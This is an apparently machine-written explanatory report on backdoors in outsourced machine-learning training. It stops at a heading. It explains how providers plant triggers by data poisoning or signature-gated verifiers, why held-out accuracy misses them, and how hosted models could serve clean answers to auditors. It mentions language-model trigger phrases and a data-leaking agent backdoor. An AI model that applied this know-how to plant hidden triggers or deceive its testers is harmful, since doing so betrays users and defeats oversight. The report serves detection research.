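# Outsourced model training: what a user can verify after specifying the architecture, and what a user can verify of a black box

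## Who specifies the model, who trains it, and what is handed over?

A machine-learning model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Training turns those examples into the model. It takes a lot of computing and a fair amount of skill, and many organisations that want a model have neither to spare, so they hire someone else to train it. This arrangement is usually called machine learning as a service. Here, the user is the party that wants the model, and the provider is the party that trains it.

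A user who outsources training has to trust the provider. A dishonest provider can deliver a model that works well on ordinary inputs but misbehaves on inputs that carry a trigger, a property known only to the provider. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. Whether the user has any chance of noticing one depends a good deal on what the user fixed before training and what the provider hands back.

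### Architecture, weights and training

Much of the research on this problem uses image classifiers in the form of neural networks. Such a network is a function F_θ that takes in N numbers (the brightness of each pixel, say) and puts out M numbers, one score for each class of image. The class with the highest score is the model's answer. In between, the calculation runs through layers. Layer i turns the numbers aᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it into new numbers by the rule

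aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is a table of numbers, bᵢ is a list of numbers and φ is a simple fixed function. A common choice of φ, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero.

The architecture is the F in this notation: how many layers there are, how large each one is, how they connect and which φ they use. The weights are θ, all the wᵢ and bᵢ together. For example, a classifier for handwritten digits might take 784 pixels, pass them through one layer of 100 units and score 10 digits. One line is enough to specify that architecture, but whoever trains the model chooses its 784 × 100 + 100 + 100 × 10 + 10 = 79,510 weights.

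To choose the weights θ, the trainer takes a set of inputs with known correct labels and looks for the θ that minimizes the total loss over that set, where the loss measures how far the network's answer is from the correct one. In its general form this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it exactly. Trainers therefore use heuristics, which typically start from random weights and improve them in small steps. Two honest runs with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random-number generator) generally end at different weights. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) point out in *Fine-Pruning* that even a well-meaning provider will return weights that are not optimal. The user therefore has no correct weights to compare with the delivered ones, and unfamiliar weights are not evidence of bad faith.

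The user can easily test the model on held-out data, which are labelled examples that the user keeps back from training. The model's accuracy is the share of these examples that it gets right.

### The threat model of 2017

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set out the scenario that later papers restate and vary. A user has a training set and wants weights for a network F. The user sends the provider a description of F (the number of layers, the size of each, the choice of φ) and the provider sends back weights θ′. Because the user does not fully trust the provider, the user runs F_θ′ on held-out data and accepts it only if

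accuracy(F_θ′, held-out data) ≥ a*

The target a* can come from what the user knows about the task, from a simpler model the user trained in-house, or from a service-level agreement, the part of a contract that states what performance the provider owes.

The dishonest provider looks for weights that reach a* on data the provider has never seen, but give a different answer from an honestly trained network on every input with the trigger. Gu and colleagues write the trigger as a function P that equals 1 on inputs with the secret property and 0 on all others. Wherever P(x) = 1, the backdoored network outputs a label l(x) that differs from the honest network's. In a targeted attack, the provider chooses that label, for example by making the network classify a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. In an untargeted attack, the provider accepts any wrong label.

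The provider may do almost anything to produce the weights, including adding poisoned examples to the training data, changing the learning rate or batch size, or skipping training and setting the weights by hand. The only limit is the architecture F, which the user has specified. This prevents the provider from attaching a separate network that detects the trigger and overrides the normal answer. The provider has to make the specified network detect the trigger through the choice of weights alone. Gu and colleagues did this for handwritten digits and traffic signs by poisoning the training data.

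In later versions, the user specifies more. In Liu and colleagues' account, the user gives the provider the training data along with the architecture. In *Dropout Attacks* (2023), the user also submits a training script, then gets back a trained network and tests it locally. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), the client specifies the training set, the training procedure, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). The provider can still mix in any amount of backdoored data, because nothing obliges it to reveal that it altered the dataset. The user can check that the delivered architecture matches the one specified, but the weights come with no record of whether the provider used the specified data, script and settings.

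Much work on outsourced training assumes a less hostile provider. *Silenzio* (2025), a scheme for training small networks on encrypted data, assumes the provider follows the protocol but tries to learn something from the data passing through. Encryption keeps that data confidential, but the scheme has no way to detect a provider who departs from the protocol, so it doesn't help a user who worries about backdoors.

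### Buying computation and buying expertise

How much of the model a user can specify depends on why they hired the provider. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a provider who sells computing power from one who sells knowledge of how to train. Its running example is a bank that hires a company, "Snoogle", to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily test accuracy on held-out applications, but Snoogle may have planted a backdoor that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few bits of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. Snoogle could then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service.

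If the bank knows exactly which algorithm it wants and lacks only the machines, the honest result is well defined, at least in principle. It is the output of that algorithm on that data with properly random numbers, and the bank can ask for evidence that Snoogle carried out the computation. If the bank is paying Snoogle to work out what to do, it hasn't specified a procedure that Snoogle could give evidence of following. Goldwasser and colleagues say this second setting is considerably harder and leave it for future work.

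They also explain why a careful user would want to fix the random seed. In their strongest constructions, the provider runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An order that specifies the architecture, data and code but not the randomness does not prevent this.

Users who buy expertise are also poorly equipped to check the work by repeating the training themselves. *NTD* (2021), which proposes a way to catch triggered inputs while a model is running, assumes that the user has a small clean validation set but little machine-learning expertise or computing power. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the tester cannot train a clean model for comparison because they lack computing power, expertise or the full training data. That assumption seems fair for most customers, since anyone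 who could train the clean model would have less reason to outsource. However, a user with enough money could order the same job from several providers and compare the results.

### What the user fixed, and what comes back

What the provider hands over does not depend on what the user specified. Some users get the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who supplies both the architecture and the weights, either as a hired provider or as the publisher of a model that the user downloads. The user may run the model as it is, train it a little further on new data (fine-tuning), or discard the weights and retrain the same architecture from scratch. Even retraining from scratch is unsafe if the backdoor is in the architecture.

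Many users get a trained model by downloading it. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) note in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, a public repository, and that the people who download it have to judge it by its parameters, without seeing how its maker trained it.

Other users never see the weights. The provider may keep the model on its own machines and give the user an endpoint, an address that accepts inputs and returns answers, even if the user supplied the training data. According to *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021), much of a company's intellectual property lies in its training data and procedure, so companies prefer to keep these private and sell only the finished model.

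A less familiar option is to hand over an encrypted model. In *slytHErin* (2023), a system for running encrypted networks, the provider encrypts the model under its own key and sends it to the client. The client runs the model on its own data and gets an encrypted prediction, which the provider must then decrypt, without learning the result. Although the client has the model file, it sees only inputs and outputs.

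The table compares the combinations. "White-box" means the user can read the complete description of the model, including its weights. "Black-box" means the user can only send inputs and see outputs.

| What the user fixed | What the user receives | Access | Term used here | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, usually data | Weights | White-box | Partially outsourced | Gu and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
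| Architecture, data, training code | Weights | White-box | Partially outsourced | *Dropout Attacks* |
| Architecture, data, code, random seed | Weights | White-box | Partially outsourced, in its strictest form | A remedy that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss |
| The task at most | Architecture and weights | White-box | Between the two | Bober-Irizar and colleagues; downloaded models |
| The task, sometimes data | Endpoint | Black-box | Fully outsourced | A hosted prediction service |
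| The task at most | Sealed file | Black-box | Fully outsourced | *slytHErin* |

Two rows need a comment. A user who downloads a complete model can read every weight, but never ordered a particular architecture and so has nothing of their own to compare it with. A user who sends data and gets back an endpoint has specified the training data, but can check no more than a user who specified nothing, because queries alone do not reveal what data went into the model.

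Commercial services have long covered more than one row of the table. In 2017 Gu and colleagues described two of them. Users of Google's Cloud Machine Learning Engine uploaded their own model definition and training data, while Amazon offered a ready-made virtual machine on which customers could run deep-learning software themselves. Demand was already heavy. Two days before the deadline of a large research conference that year, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached its ceiling of $144 an hour.

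### Other people's words

Other papers use these terms differently. Gu and colleagues call training "fully" outsourced when the user specifies the architecture and the provider does all the training, and "partially" outsourced when the user downloads a pre-trained model and adapts it. The terms here describe how much of the model the provider decides rather than how much of the training it does, so their "fully" outsourced case is partially outsourced training in the table. In the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), "outsourcing" alone implies that the user defines the architecture and provides the data. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) uses "full control" and "partial control" to describe how far the attacker controls the training process.

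"White-box" and "black-box" are more ambiguous, since some authors apply them to the attacker. Liu and colleagues call an attacker with full control over training a strong "white-box" attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use the words to describe the user's ability to detect backdoors. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, applies both words to attackers and defenders. It counts a defender as white-box only if they have the training data and the training process as well as the weights, and a user with only the weights as "gray-box". In this report, the words always describe what the user can see of the model.

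### Backdoors and undetectability, formally

The 2017 definition is good enough for experiments. Goldwasser and colleagues define what a test is and what it has to distinguish, which is necessary to prove that no test will find a backdoor.

They start from an honest training algorithm, Train, which draws labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h that answers +1 or −1 (grant the loan or refuse it). A backdoor is then a pair of efficient algorithms. The first, Backdoor, also draws examples from D, and it returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key bk. The second, Activate, takes an input x and the key and returns a new input x′ such that

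‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

for every x in some specified set of inputs. The first condition keeps the change small, with γ as the limit. The second says that the small change flips the answer. In the bank's case Snoogle runs Backdoor once, delivers h̃ and keeps bk, and the profile-cleaning service is Activate. A parallel definition covers models that output a number between −1 and 1. There the attacker also names the end of the scale it wants, and Activate has to bring the output close to it.

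Gu and colleagues' BadNets definition compares two models on the same triggered input, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues' definition compares one model's answers on two neighbouring inputs. The BadNets trigger is typically one fixed mark, such as a sticker, and anyone who learns of it can use it. Activate may compute a different change for every input, and in one of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions the change is a digital signature that only the holder of the key can produce.

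Undetectability is a claim about the two training procedures. Run Train many times and it yields a spread of honest models; run Backdoor many times and it yields a spread of backdoored ones. A tester A receives one model from one of the two and answers 1 or 0. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester,

| Pr[A answers 1 on h] − Pr[A answers 1 on h̃] | ≤ ε(n)

where n is a security parameter, roughly the size of the problem, and ε(n) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. An efficient tester is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with n. In plain terms, nobody with a realistic amount of computing does noticeably better than a coin toss.

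The variants differ only in what the tester A may see. For black-box undetectability, the tester can submit inputs and read the outputs. For white-box undetectability, it gets the model's complete description, which for a neural network means every weight and connection. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the white-box guarantee is stronger because a tester with the full description can run any query a black-box tester could and can also inspect the model's internals. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker notion for testers who see only averages over the data, such as the expected loss. They include it for completeness, but it is the closest match to the acceptance test in BadNets, where the user looks at a single average.

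*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) uses a stricter standard. It requires the two distributions of models to be close in total variation distance, the largest gap in probability that any test could produce, even when the tester sees all the weights. Unlimited computing time therefore does not help a tester detect such a backdoor.

All of these definitions need an honest procedure for comparison. Outside the simplest networks, it is not obvious what that procedure should be, since nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. Choudhary and colleagues therefore build their own reference. They add calibrated random noise to some of the weights of one honestly trained model and prove, under assumptions, that the noisy model still gives the same answer on every input. They then show that telling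 the backdoored model from this noisy reference is as hard as a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy reference is not a distribution that training would naturally produce. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the origin of the reference does not matter, because a sound detector must pass every model that behaves cleanly, with or without added noise.

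Which side is right seems to depend on the user. Someone who downloads a model of unknown origin cannot reject it just because it looks noisy, so the reference is reasonable for that user. A user who specified the training procedure is entitled to reject any model the procedure would not have produced, and the proof does not rule out a test that looks for the added noise.

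## What does good accuracy on held-out data show?

Any user can run the accuracy test from BadNets, whether they hold the weights or can only query an endpoint, because the test needs just inputs and answers.

### What n passes establish

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and the user tests it on n inputs drawn independently from the same source. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a run with no errors would happen only 5% of the time:

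(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996 and the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. A user who sees 10,000 passes and no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact bound for small medical trials and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because none of a few patients came to harm.

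Most models make some mistakes, so the user needs more tests than for a model that makes none. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) covers the case where the failure rate must not exceed p₀ and the tester expects the true rate to be about half that. At 95% confidence, its formula gives roughly 7.7/p₀ random test cases, or 7,700 for a limit of 0.1%.

Both calculations assume the user fixes n in advance. A user who looks at the results after every test and stops when they seem good enough needs a bound that holds at every step. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs one for a slightly different quantity, the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the procedure needed about 3,000 correctly labelled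 sessions on average to bound that chance below 10%.

For backdoors, the most important assumption is that the test inputs resemble the inputs the model will later receive. Li and colleagues can relax this assumption only if the tester knows how much more often each input occurs in use than in testing, and that ratio stays below a fixed limit. An attacker decides when triggered inputs appear, and if the test set contains none, the ratio for those inputs is unbounded and the guarantee no longer holds.

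### A trigger that occurs once in a million inputs

Take a trigger that turns up by chance in one ordinary input per million. The probability that 10,000 random tests all miss it is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 99%

If one input in a million carries the trigger, the user would need about three million labelled examples for a 95% chance of including even one triggered input. Accuracy is no more informative, because if the backdoored model agrees with an honest one on every input without the trigger, their true accuracies can differ by at most the share of inputs that carry it, or 0.0001 percentage points.

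The 3/n bound still holds. A model with this backdoor fails on fewer than 0.03% of inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test set. But once the model is in use, the attacker can put the sticker on a stop sign, and the model will misread that sign nearly every time, however rare such stickers were in the test data.

A trigger can also be rarer than one in a million. In their digit experiment, Gu and colleagues placed the trigger in a corner that they had checked was always dark in ordinary images. The trigger therefore never appeared in those images, and no number of random tests on them would have found it.

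### Handwritten digits and traffic signs

The digit experiment used a standard network with two convolutional layers (which detect small local patterns anywhere in an image) followed by two fully connected ones. The network reaches 99.5% accuracy when trained honestly. The trigger was either one bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. Gu and colleagues picked a random share of the training images, added copies with the trigger and the attacker's chosen labels to the training set, and retrained the same architecture. In some runs they had to adjust the step size or the batch size to make training converge.

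The experiments included two kinds of attack. In the first, a network was trained to read one digit as another whenever the trigger was present, with a separate network for each of the 90 possible pairs. With the single-pixel trigger, these networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's and sometimes slightly below it. They failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In the second attack, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up, such as a 3 as a 4. That network's error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the honest network, and it gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of triggered images. Poisoning a larger share of the training images made the backdoor more reliable but raised the error on clean images. The attack already worked when 10% of the training images were backdoored.

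The traffic sign experiment used Faster-RCNN, a much larger system that first finds candidate regions in a photograph and then classifies them. The dataset had 8,612 images of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The paper doesn't state what share of the training data was poisoned in this experiment. In the targeted attack, the network was meant to classify a stop sign with the trigger as a speed limit sign. In the random-target attack, it was meant to mislabel any sign with the trigger.

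| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, honest | 99.50% | – |
| Digits, every digit moved up by one | 99.52% | 99.44% |
| Signs, honest | 90.0% | – |
| Signs, yellow square, stop to speed limit | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Signs, bomb, stop to speed limit | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Signs, flower, stop to speed limit | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Signs, yellow square, random wrong label | 86.4% | 98.7% |

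Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled the stop sign a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

This 2017 paper showed that a provider can pass the accuracy test with a backdoored model in the user's own architecture. The digit results show this clearly. The sign results are slightly more mixed than the paper's summary, which gives the drop in accuracy on clean images as less than 1%. That holds for the yellow square and flower triggers in the targeted attack, but with the bomb trigger, average accuracy fell by 2.9 points, and accuracy on speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who required 88% overall accuracy would have rejected the bomb-trigger network, but all three networks would have passed at 85%.

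Later attacks show the same pattern with many other triggers. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) trained backdoored classifiers for digits, small photographs, traffic signs and faces, with triggers that included sunglasses, lipstick and a photo filter. Accuracy on clean data ranged from about 88% to 98%, and attack success from 90% to 100%.

A language model can also perform well on ordinary questions and still contain a backdoor. The small models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly about 88% of the time, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, they agree with the wrong suggestion almost every time.

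A small test set makes a backdoor even harder to detect. In *BadEngram* (2026), a clean language model answered 87 of 100 factual questions correctly, and a backdoored one answered 84. With 100 questions, sampling error alone can easily produce a gap of three. The clean model's score rose from 87 to 90 when the trigger phrase was added to the questions, although that model had no backdoor for the phrase to trigger.

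### Why the attacker wants a good score

A backdoor in a rejected model is worthless, so attackers train for accuracy and for the backdoor at once. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) writes the attacker's objective as a sum,

loss on clean inputs + λ × loss on triggered inputs

where λ sets how much weight the backdoor gets. The first term is what an honest provider would minimize anyway.

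The attacker's two aims, high accuracy on clean data and an effective backdoor, conflict only partly. According to the statistical analysis in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), too much poisoned data harms clean accuracy and too little leaves the backdoor weak. But for a trigger of a given size, the attack works best when the trigger shifts inputs in the direction where ordinary data thin out fastest. A trigger unlike anything in the user's data is therefore easier to plant and less likely to appear in the user's test.

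Good accuracy doesn't rule out a backdoor, even if the user keeps the held-out set secret. Secrecy stops a provider from inflating the score by training on the test answers, but the BadNets provider doesn't need to do this because the model is good at the task. Gu and colleagues measured their digit errors on images that the attacker had never seen. If a backdoor doesn't affect how the model handles ordinary inputs, the model will do well on any set of ordinary inputs, including a secret one.

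### What the test does catch

The accuracy test works well for finding faults that affect a noticeable share of ordinary inputs. If a provider stopped training too early, used bad data or returned random weights, the model will score poorly. A digit classifier that swaps 1s and 7s, for example, gets about a fifth of its answers wrong. A fault that affects 1% of inputs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 random tests, though the user may need more tests to distinguish it from the model's ordinary mistakes.

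Testing on held-out data catches some crude attacks. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack, by Shen and colleagues, in which several parties train a model together and one of them poisons 10% of the data. The resulting model misclassifies a chosen class 99% of the time, even without a trigger, so any validation set that includes the class reveals the problem.

Users learn more from the test if they break the results down by class, because a high average can include a class with low accuracy, as it did for speed limit signs with the bomb trigger. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, applies the 3/n rule to age and sex groups in the same way. Each group has fewer tests, so its bound is looser. If 10,000 error-free tests cover ten classes equally, each class has 1,000 tests and a bound of 0.3%. Users also need to know what accuracy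 to expect. Without an honestly trained network for comparison, a user who sees 76% accuracy on speed limit signs may just conclude that those signs are hard to read.

Held-out data can also expose a badly made backdoor that fires on ordinary inputs. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), one-word triggers misfired on about 1% of ordinary queries. A user who checks the model's tool use as well as its answers would find dozens of these misfires in a few thousand held-out queries. Triggers of two or three words misfired on 0.3% or less, and they also worked more reliably, so a competent attacker would choose them anyway.

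### Stress tests and searches for the worst case

In a stress test, the user replaces the random sample with deliberately unusual inputs, such as signs in snow, signs with graffiti, or loan applications with odd amounts. This can expose a backdoor if the inputs happen to include the trigger. In the random-target experiment, the honest network correctly classified 82.0% of signs with a yellow square, compared with 1.3% for the backdoored one. A dozen photographs of such signs would have revealed the backdoor. But the user would have had to think of testing yellow squares, and the attacker could have chosen a different trigger, such as a flower.

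When the possible triggers are few, the user can try them all. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) inserted candidate words one at a time into 80 sentences and checked whether the classifier's answer flipped. This identified 81% of the backdoored models with no false alarms. It missed models whose trigger was a phrase of several words, because no single word activated the backdoor. Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as phrases get longer. The main model in Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of that length.

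Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability, however small, that each test query produces a specified bad output. They then fit a curve to the ten highest values and extend it to much larger numbers of queries. Using 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse forecasts. This improves on counting failures, but it works only if test and later queries come from the same distribution and the risk rises smoothly towards the worst queries. A good backdoor breaks the second condition, because the bad output is about as unlikely as in a model without one until the trigger appears, and then it is nearly certain.

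The remaining option is a directed search, in which a program repeatedly changes an input to make a bad output more likely. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 tested such searches under unusually favorable conditions. Contestants received a language model with 1,000 planted triggers, full access to its weights, all 100 outputs that the triggers produced, and the triggers for 20 of those outputs (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). They had to find the triggers for the other 80. Many found inputs that forced the target output almost every time, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). But the best score for resemblance to the planted triggers was about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 for random guessing, so the searches had mostly found other strings that happened to work.

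Honest networks also have inputs that make them fail, so finding one is only weak evidence that the provider planted a backdoor. A search that finds none is also weak evidence that there is no backdoor. Searches do better when the trigger is simple. In TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, methods that reconstruct the trigger performed acceptably in more than half of the test rounds. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that these methods assume a small trigger that looks the same each time. An attacker who knows this can choose a different kind of trigger, and for some of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues construct, no efficient search by queries will find a triggered input.

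## What can a user learn by querying a black box?

A user who doesn't have a model's weights can check it only by querying it. How much the user learns depends on whether the model that answers the queries is the one they will rely on later.

### Sealed files and hosted services

A sealed model is a file that the user can run but not read. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who has to check such a file from a supplier before building it into a safety-critical system. Test results still apply months later, as long as nobody replaces the file. The developer can also run the file offline, so the supplier never sees the test questions. Resetting the machine between runs and trying different dates on its clock can help, because a program can count its queries or read the date, and could behave well until the audit is likely to be over.

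Users still need the provider's help to run some encrypted models. In slytHErin, for example, the provider has to decrypt every prediction, so it presumably learns at least how many queries the user makes.

A hosted model stays on the provider's machines, so the provider can replace it after the audit, log every query, and answer some customers differently from others. If the provider recognises the auditor's account, or notices thousands of odd images arriving in one afternoon, it can send those queries to a clean model and everyone else's to a backdoored one. The audit results would then be accurate for the clean model but wouldn't apply to the one other customers use.

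Hosted models also change for ordinary reasons. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) notes that companies serving language models may store the weights at lower precision to save money, add a watermark to the output, or fine-tune the model, possibly without telling customers.

The definition of black-box undetectability assumes that a tester queries one fixed function. This assumption fits a sealed file fairly well. A hosted provider can change the function between queries, so it can hide a backdoor that a tester would have found in a sealed file.

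### A backdoor behind a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues show that queries can fail completely even when the model stays fixed. Their construction uses a digital signature scheme with three algorithms. Gen produces a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk. Sign uses sk to compute a signature σ for a message. Verify uses vk to accept or reject a message and its signature, so anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of sk can make one. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if no efficient algorithm without sk can produce a new valid pair of message and signature, except with negligible probability, even after seeing signatures on messages it chooses. Such schemes exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

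The paper first gives a simpler version of the backdoor without signatures. The attacker divides the input's values into n groups and picks a secret string of n random bits. The model checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even. If all n results match the secret string, the backdoor activates. An input chosen without knowledge of the string matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than one in 10⁶¹⁶ for n = 2,048, the size that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest. The attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one value per group, plus one more value to choose the model's answer. However, other people can work out the string from the network itself, or from enough triggered inputs, and then use the backdoor themselves.

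The full version replaces the secret string with a signature. It treats the input as three parts, x = (w, y, σ), where σ is the last n bits, y is a single bit and w is everything else. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored one is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The verifier runs beside the classifier on every input. The last n bits of an ordinary input are not a valid signature, so the model returns the classifier's own answer. To use the backdoor, the provider sets y to the answer it wants, signs (w, y), and writes the signature over the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits. The provider needs no training data and no retraining, so the method works on any classifier whose inputs are long enough.

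Snoogle could not fit a signature from Ed25519, a widely used scheme, in the last digits of a loan amount, because the signature has 512 bits, or about 154 decimal digits. A scanned document has plenty of room. Short forms therefore give the bank some protection against this construction, but not against weaker secrets. A 40-bit version of the simpler scheme would need only about 12 digits, and random tests would trigger it about once in a trillion tries.

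### Why finding the backdoor means forging a signature

If a tester finds an input on which h̃ and h give different answers, the tester has produced a valid signature without the signing key, because the two can differ only when Verify accepts.

This is enough to prove black-box undetectability. Let E be the event that at least one of the tester's queries contains a valid signature. If E does not happen, every answer is exactly what the honest classifier would have given, so

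| Pr[A answers 1 on h] − Pr[A answers 1 on h̃] | ≤ Pr[E]

Anyone who knows h and vk could run the same tester, answer its queries, and pick out the first one that Verify accepts. That would be an efficient way to forge signatures, so Pr[E] must be negligible.

The argument covers every efficient way of choosing queries, including stress tests and directed searches. A directed search cannot use near misses to get closer to a valid signature, because Verify rejects a signature with one wrong bit just as it rejects random bits.

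Even reading the model does not help anyone find a triggered input, because the model contains only the public key. Reading it may well reveal the verifier, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide in this version, although they also show how to write it as network layers.

### What non-replicability adds

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove non-replicability, which concerns people who have seen the backdoor in use. The definition compares two attackers. Both have the backdoored model, but the second can also submit inputs of its choice and get back triggered versions. Each tries to produce a new pair of neighbouring inputs that the model classifies differently, and the triggered input in the pair must not be one that the attacker was given. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second attacker does at most negligibly better than the first. The comparison is needed because the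 model may have adversarial examples, small changes that fool it by accident, which either attacker might find.

In the bank's case, an applicant who buys one cleaned profile cannot use it to clean a friend's, because the signature covers the rest of the application. This protects Snoogle's business. It also limits what the bank can learn from fraud it has already caught, since even a thousand cleaned applications would not help it produce another.

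Triggered applications would still be useful evidence. If the bank changes one bit of a signed application, outside the signature, the signature no longer matches and the classifier gives its ordinary answer. An approval that disappears after any such change, however trivial, would look very odd. But the bank can run this test only once it has a triggered application, and by then someone has already used the backdoor.

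### A working version on ResNet-18

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built the signature backdoor for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*. They attached a verifier to ResNet-18, a standard image network, and tested it on CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes) and ImageNet (images scaled to 224 × 224 pixels).

The attacker hides a message and its signature in the least significant bits of the pixel values, where the change is too small to see. The message contains text the attacker chooses and the image's correct label. For each image, the model computes its ordinary scores, extracts the hidden bits from fixed positions, and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the model swaps its highest score with the score of the class just before the correct one, which produces a wrong answer.

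A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, enough for an Ed25519 signature at one bit per value. Dilithium2, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, has signatures of 2,420 bytes (19,360 bits), so Ngo and colleagues used it only on ImageNet.

| Images and signature scheme | Clean network | Backdoored, invalid signature | Backdoored, valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Ed25519 | 92.29% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
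| ImageNet, Ed25519 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| ImageNet, Dilithium2 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

The percentages are accuracy on images with hidden bits. For the invalid case, Ngo and colleagues put the message and signature in the wrong place. They report that a single wrong pixel keeps the backdoor from activating. On CIFAR-10 images without hidden bits, the clean network scored 92.26%, so the hidden bits alone make almost no difference to its accuracy.

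The implementation seems to lose part of the theoretical guarantee. In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, the signature covers the rest of the input, so a signature from one input is useless on any other. In Ngo and colleagues' published algorithm, the signature covers only the attacker's text and the label. Someone who obtained one triggered image and knew where the bits were could apparently copy them into other images and cause errors there. Signing the remaining pixels as well would fix this. The flaw doesn't help a user who has no triggered image.

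As in BadNets, the user in this scenario checks only the classifier's accuracy. The verifier is code separate from the network, so a user who can also see the architecture might notice it.

### Could the delay expose it?

The verifier adds a delay. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as ordinary inference with ResNet-18. The relative delay was smaller for ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, which are larger and already slower. Ngo and colleagues treat the delay as a drawback of the attack and suggest running the decoding in parallel to reduce it. They don't test whether a user could detect the backdoor by timing the model's responses.

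Under the formal definition, the tester sees the answers but not how long each one took, so the proof does not rule out a timing test. What follows is inference rather than a published result.

Ngo and colleagues timed the model on triggered images, but their algorithm extracts the bits and runs the verifier on every image. The delay should therefore affect ordinary images too, so a user could measure it without a triggered one. A user who knows that a sealed file should contain a ResNet-18 could time an honestly trained ResNet-18 on the same machine and would easily notice a model more than twenty times slower.

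In fully outsourced training, the user usually doesn't know what the file should contain, so a slow response might only mean that the model is large. The user also can't compare response times for triggered and ordinary inputs without having a triggered input. On a hosted service, the provider also chooses the hardware, and network delays and other customers' traffic add noise to the measurements. A careful attacker could use the shorter signature, run the verifier on a separate processor, or delay every answer to a fixed time. Timing might catch a careless provider, but a normal response time is very weak evidence that the provider is honest.

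### Searching for a trigger with queries alone

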